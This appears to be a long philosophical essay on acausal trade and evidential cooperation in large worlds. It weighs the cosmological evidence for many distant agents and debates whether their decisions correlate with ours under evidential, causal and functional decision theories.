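Astronomers can see only those regions whose light has had time to reach us since the Big Bang. In Scientific American's *Does the Multiverse Really Exist?*, the cosmologist George Ellis puts this horizon at about 42 billion light-years. Ellis is a prominent critic of multiverse theories, but he accepts that many more regions like ours lie beyond the horizon and says nearly all cosmologists do too. Carroll (2018), in *Beyond Falsifiability*, adds that there is no evidence that space closes up on itself at a scale close to that of the region we can see.

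How much more space there is depends partly on its curvature. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in a flat space, to more in a closed space, as on the surface of a globe, and to less in an open space. A closed space has a finite volume. Flat and open spaces are infinite in their simplest forms, though a flat space could wrap round on itself like a doughnut. Astronomers have looked for the repeating patterns this would produce in the sky and found none.

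Cosmologists express the curvature of space as a number, Ω_k, which is zero for a flat space, positive for an open one and negative for a closed one. *Cosmological constraints from a joint DESI DR1 Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (Forero-Sánchez, Gil-Marín and colleagues, 2026) combines maps of galaxies with measurements of the cosmic microwave background, the radiation left over from the early universe. It finds a value of 0.0028 ± 0.0011, which is open by about 2.4 standard deviations. *SPT-3G D1* (2025), which uses data from the South Pole Telescope, gives 0.0027 ± 0.0012. Curvature this slight would be noticeable only over vast distances. *It's All Ok* (2025) puts the corresponding radius of curvature at about 21 times the Hubble length, or roughly 300 billion light-years.

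The hint of an open universe may not last. When Forero-Sánchez and colleagues allowed dark energy, the unknown cause of the universe's accelerating expansion, to change over time, their curvature estimate fell to 0.0001. In *Stress-testing the spatially flat Universe*, Turner, Dhawan and colleagues (2026) used neither data from the microwave background nor a fixed model of dark energy. Their main estimates, from 0.22 to 0.33, are much larger but also much less precise, and are only about two standard deviations from flat. Earlier data from the Planck satellite alone had pointed towards a closed universe.

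In *Applications of Bayesian model averaging to the curvature and size of the Universe*, Vardanyan, Trotta and Silk (2011) calculated with 99 per cent confidence that even a closed universe would contain at least 251 Hubble spheres, regions roughly as big as the one we observe. According to *How Many Universes Do There Need To Be?*, better measurements could never raise that minimum above about 100,000, because uneven density on the largest scales looks like curvature.

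A few hundred regions, or even 100,000, might contain nobody else. Life's early appearance on Earth is some evidence that life arises easily, but Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, showed that it is also consistent with an arbitrarily low chance of life arising on such a planet. Their result depended mostly on the prior probabilities they assumed. They note that a second, independent origin of life, perhaps elsewhere in the Solar System, would be much stronger evidence that life is not extremely rare. An ordinary scientific discovery could therefore make trading partners more probable, though it would not show how often life leads to agents who reason about cooperation.

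The case for larger numbers rests on inflation, a period of extremely fast expansion in the early universe. Inflation explains why the observable region is so uniform and so nearly flat, if it stretched space by a factor of at least e⁶⁰, or about 10²⁶. According to *Emergence of life in an inflationary universe* (2019), if inflation lasted twice as long as this requires, the universe would have about 10⁷⁸ times the volume of the observable part and contain some 10¹⁰⁰ stars, enough for even very rare life to arise many times. In many models inflation is also eternal, meaning it stops in some places but continues in others and produces new regions without end.

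Measurements of the curvature of space can test part of this picture. *Spatial Curvature Falsifies Eternal Inflation* (2012) argues that a closed universe with Ω_k below about −0.0001 would rule out every form of eternal inflation in our past, while an open universe with Ω_k above 0.0001 would rule out only slow-roll eternal inflation. Recent data hint at an open universe, with Ω_k nearly thirty times that threshold. If further data confirm this, they will rule out slow-roll eternal inflation as a source of endless new regions, but an open universe could itself be infinite.

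### Observing and inferring

Ellis objects that all claims about a multiverse extrapolate from the region we can see to regions we have no information about. Ellis and Silk (2014), in *Defend the integrity of physics*, ask what evidence would persuade believers in a multiverse to abandon the idea. If no evidence would, they say, the theory is not scientific.

Vilenkin and Tegmark defend the multiverse against Ellis in *The Case for Parallel Universes*. Tegmark argues that parallel universes are a prediction of theories rather than a theory themselves, and that physicists can test a theory without checking all of its predictions. General relativity has passed many tests in places we can observe, so physicists also take seriously what it implies about the inside of a black hole, from which no one could report back. Observations of the microwave background have confirmed several predictions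 of inflation, and Tegmark concludes that we should take inflation's other predictions seriously too, including a universe much larger than the part we see.

The observations that support inflation do not single out the kind that goes on for ever, as Ellis points out. They therefore support a universe larger than the observable part better than they support an infinite one. Some versions of inflation make further predictions. For example, if our region began as a bubble in an inflating space, collisions with other bubbles could have left circular marks in the microwave background. Astronomers have searched for these marks, and Carroll notes that the searches limit how often such bubbles can form. This fits the view in *Conceptual Challenges on the Road to the Multiverse* (2019) that observations can falsify some particular multiverse scenarios but not the multiverse in general.

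Indirect evidence can also favour a multiverse. In 1987 the physicist Steven Weinberg considered a multiverse in which the density of dark energy differs from region to region. Where it is too high, galaxies never form and there is nobody to measure it. Weinberg argued that observers should therefore expect a value that is not zero but lies near the limits known at the time. Astronomers found such a value in 1998, and Carroll holds that physicists were right to become more confident in the multiverse because of it. Ellis and Silk object that a multiverse could explain whatever value astronomers found, since every value occurs somewhere. But a theory on which every value occurs can still imply that most observers will see values within a certain range. Working out that range, however, requires a way of counting observers in an infinite space, and physicists have not agreed on one. Carroll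 thinks that in a century our credence in a multiverse could still be anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

Much of this dispute concerns regions with different laws of physics, but acausal trade needs only enough additional space like ours, and Ellis accepts that there is more. The probability of a hypothesis also matters more to a decision than whether the hypothesis counts as science. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* classes multiverses as a philosophical proposal but allows that quite persuasive plausibility arguments can support one. The existence of many distant agents is therefore among the best supported of the six premises, although the evidence is weaker for an infinite number of agents than for a large finite number.

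### Whether their decisions correlate with ours

Evidence that a distant agent's decision correlates with ours has to come from understanding why agents act as they do. Observing the agent would not establish the correlation, even if we had a telescope powerful enough to look past the cosmic horizon. Oesterheld gives the example of Anna, who injures her right arm, bandages it with her left hand and calls a doctor. Someone who has seen only this can predict that Bob, when he injures his left arm, will bandage that arm and not his right one or Anna's. The observer understands the purpose of Anna's action and can therefore tell which parts of it will carry over to Bob.

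Psychologists can test inferences like this among humans. They could ask people in one country to predict from their own choices how strangers in another will choose, and see how often they are right. But all the participants would belong to one species and share its evolutionary history. Physicists who make claims about regions beyond the horizon have equations that have passed tests in the part of the universe we can observe. But nobody has a comparable theory of how similar two minds must be for one's decision to be evidence of the other's, and Oesterheld suspects that the problem has no simple solution.

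The suffering reducer can judge whether the art lovers switched only from her general knowledge of minds and her own choice. That is enough for EDT, which needs only probabilities. Players in the donation game also choose before they hear what the others wrote. They eventually receive their winnings, while the suffering reducer never sees hers. But she wants there to be less suffering whether or not she hears about it, so never seeing the benefit gives her no reason to discount it.

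### Why results cannot settle which theory is right

A complete record of what every agent did and what followed, over any number of repetitions, would still not show whether EDT is correct. In a passage that Oesterheld quotes, Yudkowsky calls evidential and causal decision theory "eternally unfalsifiable", and says the same of his own timeless decision theory. Their supporters agree about what follows from the act an agent performs, but disagree about what would have followed from an act she did not perform, which nobody can observe. A causalist can therefore see twenty copies collect $38 each without doubting her theory.

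This counts equally against every decision theory, so it gives no reason to prefer CDT. Oesterheld adds that cooperation between similar agents brings real benefits. He imagines a planet that regularly creates near-copies of its inhabitants, who then play games such as the donation game and have offspring in proportion to their winnings. Agents who cooperate with their near-copies and defect against everyone else will outbreed agents who always defect.

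A causalist can accept all of this. Let P be the average fraction of a cooperator's fellow players who cooperate, and let Q be the same fraction for a defector. Cooperators earn more than defectors when P − Q exceeds 5/38, the same threshold that EDT gives for p − q. But P and Q are frequencies that a biologist could count, whereas p and q are one player's degrees of belief. The cooperators on this planet earn more because they play against other cooperators. If a large population were assigned to groups at random, P and Q would be almost equal and defectors would earn about $5 more.

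The result, like the one-boxers' winnings, therefore shows which disposition is advantageous, not which act is rational for an agent who already exists. It also gives little support to trade with distant agents, because natural selection favours cooperators only if the benefits reach others who share their tendency to cooperate. Oesterheld says this could in principle happen across a multiverse, but suspects that almost no creature with at most human abilities can help genomes outside its own surroundings.

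### Why checking would defeat the purpose

It can be a mistake for a follower of EDT to find out more about her partners, because a reliable forecast like the postal worker's takes away the evidence that her own choice would have provided. A player who learns that eighteen of the other nineteen will defect can expect $2 if she cooperates and $7 if she defects, so she defects. She would also have defected if the postal worker had said that all nineteen would cooperate, because she would have expected $38 from cooperating and $43 from defecting.

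Oesterheld sums this up as "lack of knowledge is evidential power", adapting a phrase from the writer Paul Almond. Twenty near-copies who would otherwise cooperate should each be willing to pay up to $33 to keep the postal worker quiet. Oesterheld warns that research into whether distant agents cooperate could do harm in the same way, unless the people who learn of it are updateless.

A reason that holds only while one is ignorant may seem suspicious, although many good reasons are like this. People insure their houses because they don't know whether there will be a fire. But someone who could foresee the future would buy insurance in some cases and not in others. A player in the donation game knows that she would defect whatever she foresaw, so she might wonder why she shouldn't defect now.

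An evidentialist can answer that this suspicion is only the dominance argument with a forecaster added. If the others are exact copies who hear the same forecast, she cannot take advantage of their cooperation, because they will defect if she does. The suspicion therefore gives a committed evidentialist little new reason to change her mind. With distant agents there is also no forecaster to consult, although general knowledge of how evolved creatures behave could have a similar but weaker effect.

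Voting in a large electorate is a more familiar case. A single vote is very unlikely to decide the result, but one supporter's decision to vote may be evidence that others will vote too. If it raises her estimate of the chance that each of a million fellow supporters will vote by a tenth of a percentage point, she should expect a thousand more votes for her party. Leslie suggests that thoughts such as "What if everybody in my party stayed in bed?" may already help to get people to the polls. The voter would lose this reason if she learned in advance how everyone else would vote, but few people would consider it suspect because of that.

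The comparison with voting supports acausal trade less than it might seem to. People also vote out of duty, or because there is a small chance that their vote will break a tie, so high turnout does not show that they treat their own choice as evidence of what others will do. Voters can also consult polls and past turnout, so their own decision tells them little more about how others will act, and after the election they can compare their expectations with the count. The suffering reducer has no such data about agents in other universes, either before or after acting.

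### How people actually reason

Experiments suggest that some people treat their own choice as evidence, but the findings are hard to interpret. Of the twenty friends who played Hofstadter's game, fourteen defected and six cooperated, and few of them gave his argument as their reason. The physicist Sidney Nagel wanted to cooperate but defected because he decided to treat everyone else's choice as already fixed. Chris Morgan gave up trying to predict the others and cooperated on the result of a coin toss.

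The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky obtained more systematic results in 1992 with a prisoner's dilemma in which they sometimes told players what the other person had chosen. Oesterheld quotes the figures from a later paper by Pothos and colleagues. Players defected 97 per cent of the time when told that the other person had defected, 84 per cent when told that the other person had cooperated, and only 63 per cent when told nothing.

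Only 3 or 16 per cent of players cooperated after learning what the other person had done, depending on the news, but 37 per cent cooperated when they knew nothing. Causal reasoning does not explain this pattern, because someone who would defect after either piece of news should also defect without any. If each player behaved consistently, at most 19 per cent would cooperate after one kind of news or the other, so no more than that should have cooperated without news. Oesterheld points out that one would expect this pattern if people treat their own choice as evidence of the other person's, because news about the other person makes that evidence redundant. Altruism or concern for reputation should have made players more willing to cooperate once they knew that the other person had done so. The standard explanation, however, is that the players were irrational. They may simply have failed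 to think through what they would do in each case.

Fischer (2009) found that people were more likely to cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma if they thought their opponent would probably make the same choice as they did. This too fits the evidentialist account, but people who have already decided to cooperate may persuade themselves that their opponent will do the same, so as not to feel foolish. Other experiments suggest motives unrelated to similarity. Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013), for example, found that a video image of another participant, a subtle cue that reputation might be at stake, affected whether people cooperated.

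Even a clear result would not show how people ought to reason. If every player treated their own choice as evidence, a causalist could say that they were all making the same mistake. Most people also make errors with probabilities, and the right answers don't depend on how many people get them wrong. The experiments matter more for estimating how many agents our choices are evidence about. Oesterheld tentatively concludes that most people lack strong intuitions for treating their choices as evidence in everyday life, so those who take the argument seriously do not correlate strongly with the average person. If the same is true elsewhere, correlated agents make up a smaller share of any distant population.

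### The lack of feedback

Suppose the suffering reducer estimates her influence over art lovers at two percentage points. That is above her threshold of just over one point, so she switches. Suppose also that someone who understood minds much better would estimate it at a hundredth of a point. Each time she switches, she then gives up a unit of suffering reduction for an expected return of about a hundredth of a unit, and nothing she ever experiences will reveal the mistake.

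Most estimates of probability do not have this problem. A forecaster who often announces a 70 per cent chance of rain can check whether it rains on about 70 per cent of those days. In general, a piece of evidence E changes the odds between two hypotheses, here that her influence is strong or weak, according to Bayes's rule:

P(strong | E) / P(weak | E) = [P(E | strong) / P(E | weak)] × [P(strong) / P(weak)].

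After switching, the suffering reducer is equally likely to make any given observation whether her influence is strong or weak. The first ratio on the right is therefore 1, and her opinion does not change, however many times she acts on it.

Before she acts, she can still learn from research on how humans and other animals make decisions, which might reasonably raise or lower her estimate. But this research can show only how well one mind predicts another among creatures on Earth, and she has to extend the result to minds nobody will ever study. She also cannot avoid the problem by assuming that her influence is zero. If that assumption is wrong, she may be missing a large benefit, and she will not find that out either.

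The lack of feedback therefore does not show that her influence is too weak to matter. It does mean that her estimate is only as good as the reasoning behind it, and experience will never correct a bias in that reasoning. The threshold in her case is so low that a little wishful thinking could push her estimate above it, and she could then keep making the same sacrifice for the rest of her life without any sign that it was pointless.

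## Whether there is a fact about which decisions are correlated

A suffering reducer who estimates her influence over art lovers at two percentage points will never learn whether that estimate was too high. There may be a true figure that she simply can't discover. But there may also be no true figure, and her influence may consist only in what she happens to believe.

### What it means for two single decisions to correlate

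Suppose Alice and Bob each make one choice, to cooperate or defect. Before deciding, Alice assigns probabilities to the four possible outcomes as follows.

| | Bob cooperates | Bob defects |
|---|---|---|
| Alice cooperates | 40% | 10% |
| Alice defects | 10% | 40% |

She gives Bob a 0.4/0.5 = 80 per cent chance of cooperating if she cooperates and a 20 per cent chance if she defects, so her acausal influence over him is 60 points. In the sense that matters to EDT, Alice's decision correlates with Bob's if and only if

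P_A(Bob cooperates | Alice cooperates) ≠ P_A(Bob cooperates | Alice defects).

P_A stands for Alice's degrees of belief, and Bob's may differ. If he put 25 per cent in every cell, he would agree with Alice that each of them has an even chance of cooperating, but he would see no correlation between their decisions.

A correlation of this kind is a matter of conditional credence, not frequency, so Oesterheld can find one between copies even when their record shows none. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), Ahmed likewise distinguishes statistical correlations from conditional credences, and says that evidential decision theory (EDT) relies on the credences.

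Knowing a frequency can even remove a correlation. *When to take one box, when to take two* (2026) considers embezzlers in a prisoner's dilemma, drawn from a population in which a certain fraction would cooperate. If one of them knows that fraction, and knows that people choose independently, her own choice is no evidence about her partner's. If she is unsure of the fraction, her choice is slight evidence about it, and so about her partner's choice. Suppose she knows about as much as if she had watched 2a earlier embezzlers, half of whom cooperated. Her partner's chance of cooperating is then (a + 1)/(2a + 1) if she cooperates and a/(2a + 1) if she defects, a difference of 1/(2a + 1). That is about five percentage points if 2a is 20, and a tenth of a point if 2a is 1,000. The two embezzlers and their brains are the same in every case, so the correlation cannot be a property of the pair alone.

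### A belief with little to check it against

Now suppose Alice and Bob are computer programs that can read each other's code. They are about equally complex, so neither can run the other to see what it will do before deciding. Alice looks for clues instead, and notices that the two programs have a similar structure or came from the same training process. She still doesn't know what either will do, but she now thinks they are more likely to do the same thing, so she follows EDT and cooperates.

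Her confidence depends on rules of thumb for reading code, which she learned by predicting what programs do and checking whether she was right. But her decision rests on two predictions, what Bob does if she cooperates and what he does if she defects, and she will test only one. If she is a deterministic program, the other case was always mathematically impossible, and no calculation can show what Bob would have done in it.

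Two reasoners could therefore be equally good at predicting what programs do and still disagree about whether one program's choice is evidence about another's. Experience would correct their mistakes about what programs do, but it would do much less to resolve this disagreement. The difficulty would remain even if Alice could watch everything Bob did, so it isn't due only to the lack of feedback from distant regions.

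An agent who doubts a correlation may also never get the evidence that would test her doubt. If Alice thinks her choice is no evidence about Bob's, she defects, and so never sees how he acts when she cooperates. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025), a mathematical study of agents who treat themselves as part of the world they predict, analyses equilibria in which each agent makes its best response to beliefs that its observations don't contradict. Cooperation between twins can be an equilibrium of this kind when their beliefs allow for a correlation between their choices. It is never a Nash equilibrium, the standard kind, in which no player could gain by changing only her own move. In the study's most general setting, the equilibria that rest on private beliefs have almost no connection to those that rest on common knowledge.

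If Alice sometimes cooperated at random to see what Bob does, she would learn little about what he does when she makes a considered decision. She also would not see his response if he lived beyond the cosmic horizon.

Evidence still limits what she can reasonably believe. She could watch many pairs of similar programs and count how often they make the same choice. If four pairs in five match, her table fits the count better than Bob's even spread does. It is harder to decide which pairs resemble her and Bob in the right way. Programs with a similar structure might match more often than programs with a similar training history, and she cannot tell from the count which group she and Bob belong to. For distant agents, she has no pairs to count.

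### When only one side believes in the correlation

In the two-world example, where switching gives the other agent 100 and keeping to one's own cause earns 1, such a disagreement can lead one agent to switch and get nothing in return. Suppose Alice, the suffering reducer, thinks Bob has a 60 per cent chance of switching if she switches and a 40 per cent chance if she doesn't. Switching is then worth 60 to her and keeping to her cause 1 + 40 = 41, so she switches. Bob, the art lover, thinks Alice has an even chance of switching whatever he does. Switching is worth 50 to him and keeping to his cause 51, so he doesn't switch.

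| Who believes in the correlation | Alice gets | Bob gets |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 100 | 100 |
| Only Alice | 0 | 101 |
| Neither | 1 | 1 |

Bob benefits from Alice's belief and gets slightly more than if he had shared it. But the outcome refutes neither of them, because Alice had allowed for a 40 per cent chance that Bob would not switch, and Bob never finds out what else would have been true if he had switched.

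If Alice had known Bob's view, she could have predicted his decision, and her own would have given her no further evidence about it. When she doesn't know his view, she should allow for the possibility that her decision is no evidence about his. Suppose there is a probability r that Bob thinks about correlations as she does, that her figures of 60 and 40 per cent apply only in that case, and that otherwise he keeps to his cause whatever she does. Her influence is then 0.6r − 0.4r = 0.2r. This exceeds the threshold of one percentage point if r is more than 5 per cent, so her influence can be large enough even if Bob probably doesn't think as she does.

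Treutlein also considered adding uncertainty about whether the other players are similar enough for ECL. He concluded that each player's ordinary beliefs about the others' types can include it, so it needs no separate treatment.

Treutlein's account of equilibrium assumes that the players share a single joint belief about what everyone will do. He uses Wolfgang Spohn's idea of a dependency equilibrium, in which each player's action has the best expected value under that belief, given that she performs it. Mutual cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma is one such equilibrium. But Treutlein proves that any outcome that leaves some players better off than a Nash equilibrium, and none worse off, is also a dependency equilibrium, so Alice cannot use the concept to decide which joint belief to hold. He also assumes that the players have a common prior about one another's types, and leaves the case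 without a common prior to future work. If Alice and Bob model minds differently, they may not share a joint belief.

### Whether the correlation is logical

Many supporters of acausal trade would say that Bob is mistaken. If he and Alice run the same algorithm on the same input, it is a mathematical truth that they produce the same output, whatever either of them believes. Functional decision theory rests on this idea, as does Oesterheld's view that the correlation is closer to a logical one. *Cheating Death in Damascus* (Levinstein and Soares, 2020) describes an agent as an instance of a decision algorithm combined with beliefs and goals. When the agent imagines the algorithm giving a different output, it imagines all the instances changing together. *Notes on "Can you control the past?"* adds that if your algorithm runs in many places, there is no further fact about which instance is really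 you.

The philosopher William MacAskill denies that there is a fact about which algorithm a physical process runs. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019), he imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly where the first does not. Given 2 + 3, the first shows 5 and the second −5. Whether they run the same algorithm depends on how people in the foreign country use the minus sign, and nothing inside the machines determines that. If the sign marks negative numbers there too, the foreign calculator adds the numbers and then reverses the sign, so the algorithms differ. If it marks positive numbers, both calculators just add, so the algorithms are the same.

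MacAskill adds that on most accounts of computation, a single process runs very many algorithms at once. If some part of the US economy happened to share the structure of a person's decision procedure, she would have to treat that part of the economy as varying with her choice.

*Functional Decision Theory*, a 2026 blog post, revived the objection. A commenter on the post replied that the calculators do run the same algorithm, because knowing one calculator's output helps in working out the other's. The commenter then imagined twins written in two programming languages that are identical except that capital and small letters swap roles. Translating a program between the languages never changes its behaviour, so each twin can prove that if she cooperates, the other does too.

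This is a good answer for twins with an exact translation between them, since any competent reasoner would accept the proof. But it defines sameness by what an agent can infer about one output from another, so it relies on conditional credences again. EDT works without the stricter notion of sameness, since someone who has seen one calculator's display can predict the other's, whatever the minus sign means.

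Schwarz makes a different objection in *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018). A follower of functional decision theory must consider what would happen if a mathematical function gave an output it does not actually give, and Schwarz says there are no good models for supposing something mathematically impossible. Mathematicians do it to derive a contradiction, from which anything follows. By that standard, if the theory recommended taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem, the opaque box would be empty, but it would also contain a million dollars and a round square. Kocurek notes in *Counterpossibles, Functional Decision Theory, and Artificial Agents* that the theory's proponents admit they have no satisfactory account of such suppositions.

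The difficulty is worse for agents who are merely similar. *Functional Decision Theory* accepts that a person can assign a probability to her twin cooperating given that she cooperates, but finds no privileged fact about how the twin's algorithm would differ if hers were different. Another reader objected that causal theories have the same trouble, because standard definitions of a causal intervention are circular. That may be a problem for causal theories, but it does not show that there is such a fact about the twin.

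### Agents who only approximate a theory

Even if there were a plain fact about whether two agents run the same algorithm, too few agents might share one to support much trade. Kollin (2022), in *FDT defects in a realistic Twin Prisoners' Dilemma*, points out that real agents have limited computing power, so they can only approximate functional decision theory, and different agents will probably take different shortcuts. If Alice and Bob do so, their procedures are different functions. When Alice imagines hers giving another output, Bob's output stays the same, so she does better by defecting. Bob reasons the same way, and the two defect against each other in the kind of case that was supposed to show the theory's advantage over causal decision theory.

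Alice might hope that she and Bob happen to use the same approximation. Kollin answers that there are probably infinitely many approximations, and that the slightest difference would end cooperation. Kollin compares her to a causalist who regards an exact physical copy as himself, and who would cooperate with the copy only until someone changed the colour of one of their rooms.

Kollin proposes using conditional probabilities instead. Alice and Bob are both trying to do what the ideal theory recommends, so each one's choice is evidence of what it recommends, and therefore of what the other does. Suppose Alice thinks the ideal theory is equally likely to recommend cooperating or defecting, and that she and Bob each follow it with probability c and err independently. Bob then cooperates with probability c² + (1 − c)² if she does, and 2c(1 − c) if she does not. Her influence is the difference,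 (2c − 1)². This is 36 percentage points if c is 80 per cent, but only 4 if c is 60 per cent. Four points would be too few for the donation game, but enough for the two-world example.

ECL therefore has to rely on evidential correlation. Running the same algorithm would firmly establish a correlation between exact twins, but hardly any distant agent is an exact twin. Evidence can link agents who differ in many ways, though the estimated correlation then depends on who makes the estimate. Kollin also warns that the correlation could be much weaker if agents develop from different starting principles instead of working from a shared ideal. Different starting principles seem more likely for civilisations that have never been in contact.

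### The comparison with Kant's maxims

Nobody has a general method for making the estimate. Oesterheld doesn't expect to find one simpler than whatever follows from a full theory of rational choice and a theory of "naturalized induction", which would explain how an agent should learn about a world that it is part of. Neither theory is complete.

He compares the task with one in Kant's ethics. Kant held that people should act only on maxims, or principles, that they could will to be a law for everyone. But an act can fit many maxims. A man who breaks a promise to take a stranger to hospital might be acting on the maxim of breaking promises whenever something more important comes up, or on the narrower one of breaking them to save a life. Similarly, the suffering reducer's switch could be a case of helping strangers when it takes little sacrifice, or of following an unusual argument in decision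 theory. The first description covers many more agents, so the two lead to different estimates of her influence.

The suffering reducer cannot just pick the description that suits her. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who would like everyone to follow the rule "cooperate, unless your name is Dennis". Dennis wants the exception because it benefits him, and a player called Dana has the same reason to want one for herself. If Dennis defects for that reason, he should expect others to do the same. More generally, someone who acts only for a particular reason learns nothing about agents who don't know or care about that reason. The suffering reducer should therefore ask what actually motivates her. This rules out descriptions chosen for convenience, but may still leave several.

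Oesterheld thinks it makes more sense to speak of a correct answer about correlations than about Kant's maxims. An act may have no single correct maxim, whereas any solution to the problems of induction and rational choice would imply which decisions are correlated. He holds this view even though he concedes that such solutions probably depend on priors. If they do, an answer about correlations may be correct only relative to a prior.

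A preference for simple hypotheses would narrow the range of acceptable priors. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* uses Occam's razor to justify giving a high probability to another agent being identical to oneself, because a universe with two identical agents is simpler. This helps with identical agents, but it doesn't tell us how correlated the decisions of a suffering reducer and an art lover are if their minds evolved separately.

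### Whether subjectivity removes the reason to act

Expected-value reasoning always depends on the reasoner's beliefs. Two neighbours with similar houses may judge the risk of fire differently, and each can still have a good reason to buy insurance or to go without. If reasons required an agent-independent probability, people would lack most of the reasons they act on. So if the suffering reducer accepts EDT and sincerely puts her influence above the threshold, she has a reason to switch, even if there is no further fact about how strongly her decision is correlated with the art lovers'.

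The neighbours, though, can use an insurer's records to correct an estimate that is far out. Beliefs about correlated decisions have comparable support only in extreme cases. A person is mistaken if she denies that an exact copy of her in identical surroundings will choose as she does, or if she expects people who she knows ridicule the idea to match her cooperation. Distant civilisations fall between these cases. One careful person might estimate her influence over them at half a percentage point, and another with the same evidence might estimate hers at five. In the two-world example, under EDT, the first should keep to her cause and the second should switch.

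If, as some philosophers hold, a body of evidence supports exactly one degree of belief in any proposition, then at least one of these two people is wrong, but they cannot tell which without a method for finding the right figure. The person who switches can argue that distant minds resemble theirs more than the other person thinks, but she cannot point to a measurement that the other has overlooked. Her own gains also depend on art lovers seeing the resemblance, so she has to allow for the chance that many of them, after equally careful thought, do not.

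## Correlation with distant agents who have different values

In the donation game, exact copies make the best partners because each player wants money for herself. The suffering reducer has no such gain from copies, because a copy in a distant region is already relieving suffering there. If she switches to art, the copy probably will too, so cooperating would sacrifice the copy's relief work as well as her own. If she cared only about her own comfort, she and a distant copy would each want something different, but neither could help the other.

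So she needs what Treutlein calls "similar agents with differing values", and they must care what happens in her region. Critics of the fourth premise suspect that whatever makes two agents similar enough to correlate usually also gives them the same values.

### One decision theory, many values

Oesterheld defends the premise by arguing that agents with different values can use the same decision theory. The formula for EDT does not restrict which values an agent uses. The suffering reducer can apply it to amounts of suffering, and the art lover can apply it to amounts of art. Both can follow the same rule and accept the same argument for cooperating.

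However, compatibility is a weak condition. Anyone may play chess, yet chess players are not a random sample of humanity. Similarly, whatever leads an agent to accept EDT may also influence what she cares about. Accepting EDT also doesn't guarantee that two agents' choices correlate. The two careful people who estimated their influence at half a percentage point and at five percentage points could both accept it and still act differently.

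### DiGiovanni's objection

DiGiovanni draws the strongest conclusion from this worry. His model of decision-making suggests that agents correlate much more with those who share their values. If so, a compromise that gave more weight to closely correlated agents would consist mostly of the agent's own goals, and she would act much as if she had never heard of ECL. He thinks this holds at least for humans and early AI systems, and probably for advanced superintelligences too.

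Whether the conclusion follows depends on how much stronger the correlation is. In the two-world example, with suffering reducers and art lovers equally common, a tenfold difference would not make switching a mistake. It could if the gains from trade were smaller, so being "much more correlated" can rule out some trades but not others. DiGiovanni claims only that ECL *might* not guide action. He later judged that the argument basically holds up, though he considers other questions more important.

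Buhler's *Why I think ECL shouldn't make you update your cause prio* (2023) reaches a similar conclusion in steps that readers can examine separately. He accepts that any human should in theory engage in ECL, but denies that doing so should change what anyone does in practice. When he eventually published the essay, he wrote that DiGiovanni had made the same case better. He also warned that he had stated his views more strongly than he held them.

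### Three conditions for correlation

According to Buhler, two agents' decisions correlate only if the agents have compatible decision theories, form beliefs in similar ways and have received compatible evidence. He thinks Oesterheld often assumes that compatible decision theories are enough.

The two people reach different estimates from the same evidence because they process it differently. Differences in evidence also matter, since two players who think exactly alike may still choose differently if only one has heard the postal worker's forecast.

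Strictly requiring similar thinking and similar evidence is too demanding, though. Suppose Alice and Bob reach the same beliefs by different reasoning from different evidence, including the belief that they share all their relevant beliefs and their decision theory. If that theory is EDT, both should cooperate, however they reached their beliefs.

One answer is that Alice could be wrong about Bob. He might be a machine that always cooperates. If she mistakes him for a reasoner like herself, she will cooperate, even though he would also have cooperated if she had defected. Whether her belief is justified therefore depends on how Bob chooses.

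An evidentialist can accept this and reduce her estimate by the chance that Bob is such a machine. She can also accept that agents seldom reach the same beliefs unless they think alike and have seen similar things. The conditions on belief and evidence then indicate which agents are likely to correlate, though some agents who don't meet them will still correlate.

### How fragile the correlation is

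Buhler considers it extremely hard for two agents to meet all three conditions. Human reasoning is messy, so the same fact can affect Alice differently depending on her mood, or on the voice and status of the person who mentions it. These small differences could grow until they change her decision, so the decisions of two versions of Alice on different days might not correlate.

He uses himself as an example. On an ambitious day, he would start by assuming that another agent's decision does not correlate with his. He would then look for reasons to think otherwise, revise his estimate and work out whether to cooperate. On a less ambitious day, he would skip the search for reasons and defect. He expects most people who accept superrationality to follow an entirely different procedure.

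These examples show that the match between two agents is unreliable, but their decisions can still be correlated. Buhler assumes for simplicity that two decisions either correlate or do not. This makes small disturbances look more damaging than they are, because EDT's recommendation depends on the size of p − q.

The earlier calculation for agents who approximate an ideal theory applies here too, with moods in place of errors. Suppose two agents have a line of reasoning in common that is equally likely to favour cooperating or defecting. Each follows it with probability f, and otherwise an accident such as a passing mood decides, with an even chance either way. The influence of one over the other is then

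p − q = f².

If accidents decide half the time, the influence is 25 percentage points. If they decide four times in five, it is still 4 points.

The calculation assumes that the agents share a line of reasoning, which two strangers might not. But it shows that moods and accidents are a poor reason for singling out agents with different values, because they weaken both Alice's correlation with an art lover and her correlation with the version of herself that has not yet had lunch. If both correlations fall by the same proportion, the balance between what she gains from art lovers and what she loses through other suffering reducers does not change. Buhler needs a further argument that differences in values come with a much weaker correlation.

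### Whether similar minds need a common origin

Buhler argues by analogy with evolution. Animals that look and behave alike have usually inherited the likeness from a common ancestor. Unrelated species sometimes evolve the same features independently, but much less often. He thinks that correlated decisions likewise come mostly from a shared origin, meaning shared experiences, genes or mental architecture. These also strongly influence values. So if Alice learns that a distant agent correlates with her, she has strong evidence that its values are not a random draw from those of superrational agents across the multiverse.

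To support the claim about origins, he imagines that Alice has just had lunch and is about to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. Is her decision more likely to correlate with that of Alice before lunch, or of a random superrational stranger from somewhere in the multiverse? Almost anyone would pick Alice before lunch.

That answer is right about any single pair of agents, but the claim is about all the agents correlated with Alice, and the mix of those agents also depends on how many of each kind exist. Suppose a near-copy of Alice has an even chance of correlating with her and a random stranger has a chance of one in a million. If there are ten million strangers for every near-copy, Alice should expect twenty correlated strangers for every correlated near-copy. Buhler could reply that one in a million is far too high. Nobody knows the real figure. The claim is true only if, as minds become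 less like Alice's, the chance of correlation falls faster than the number of such minds rises.

The comparison with animals is also loose. Animals on Earth can be alike because they inherited traits from common ancestors, but civilisations that have never interacted have no common ancestor. If a distant region contains someone with Alice's genes and memories, it is because a similar history happened to occur there. For distant agents, "shared origin" can therefore mean only similar histories, and the claim becomes that minds correlate mainly when their histories are very similar. That may be true, but the rarity of independent evolution on Earth is little evidence for it.

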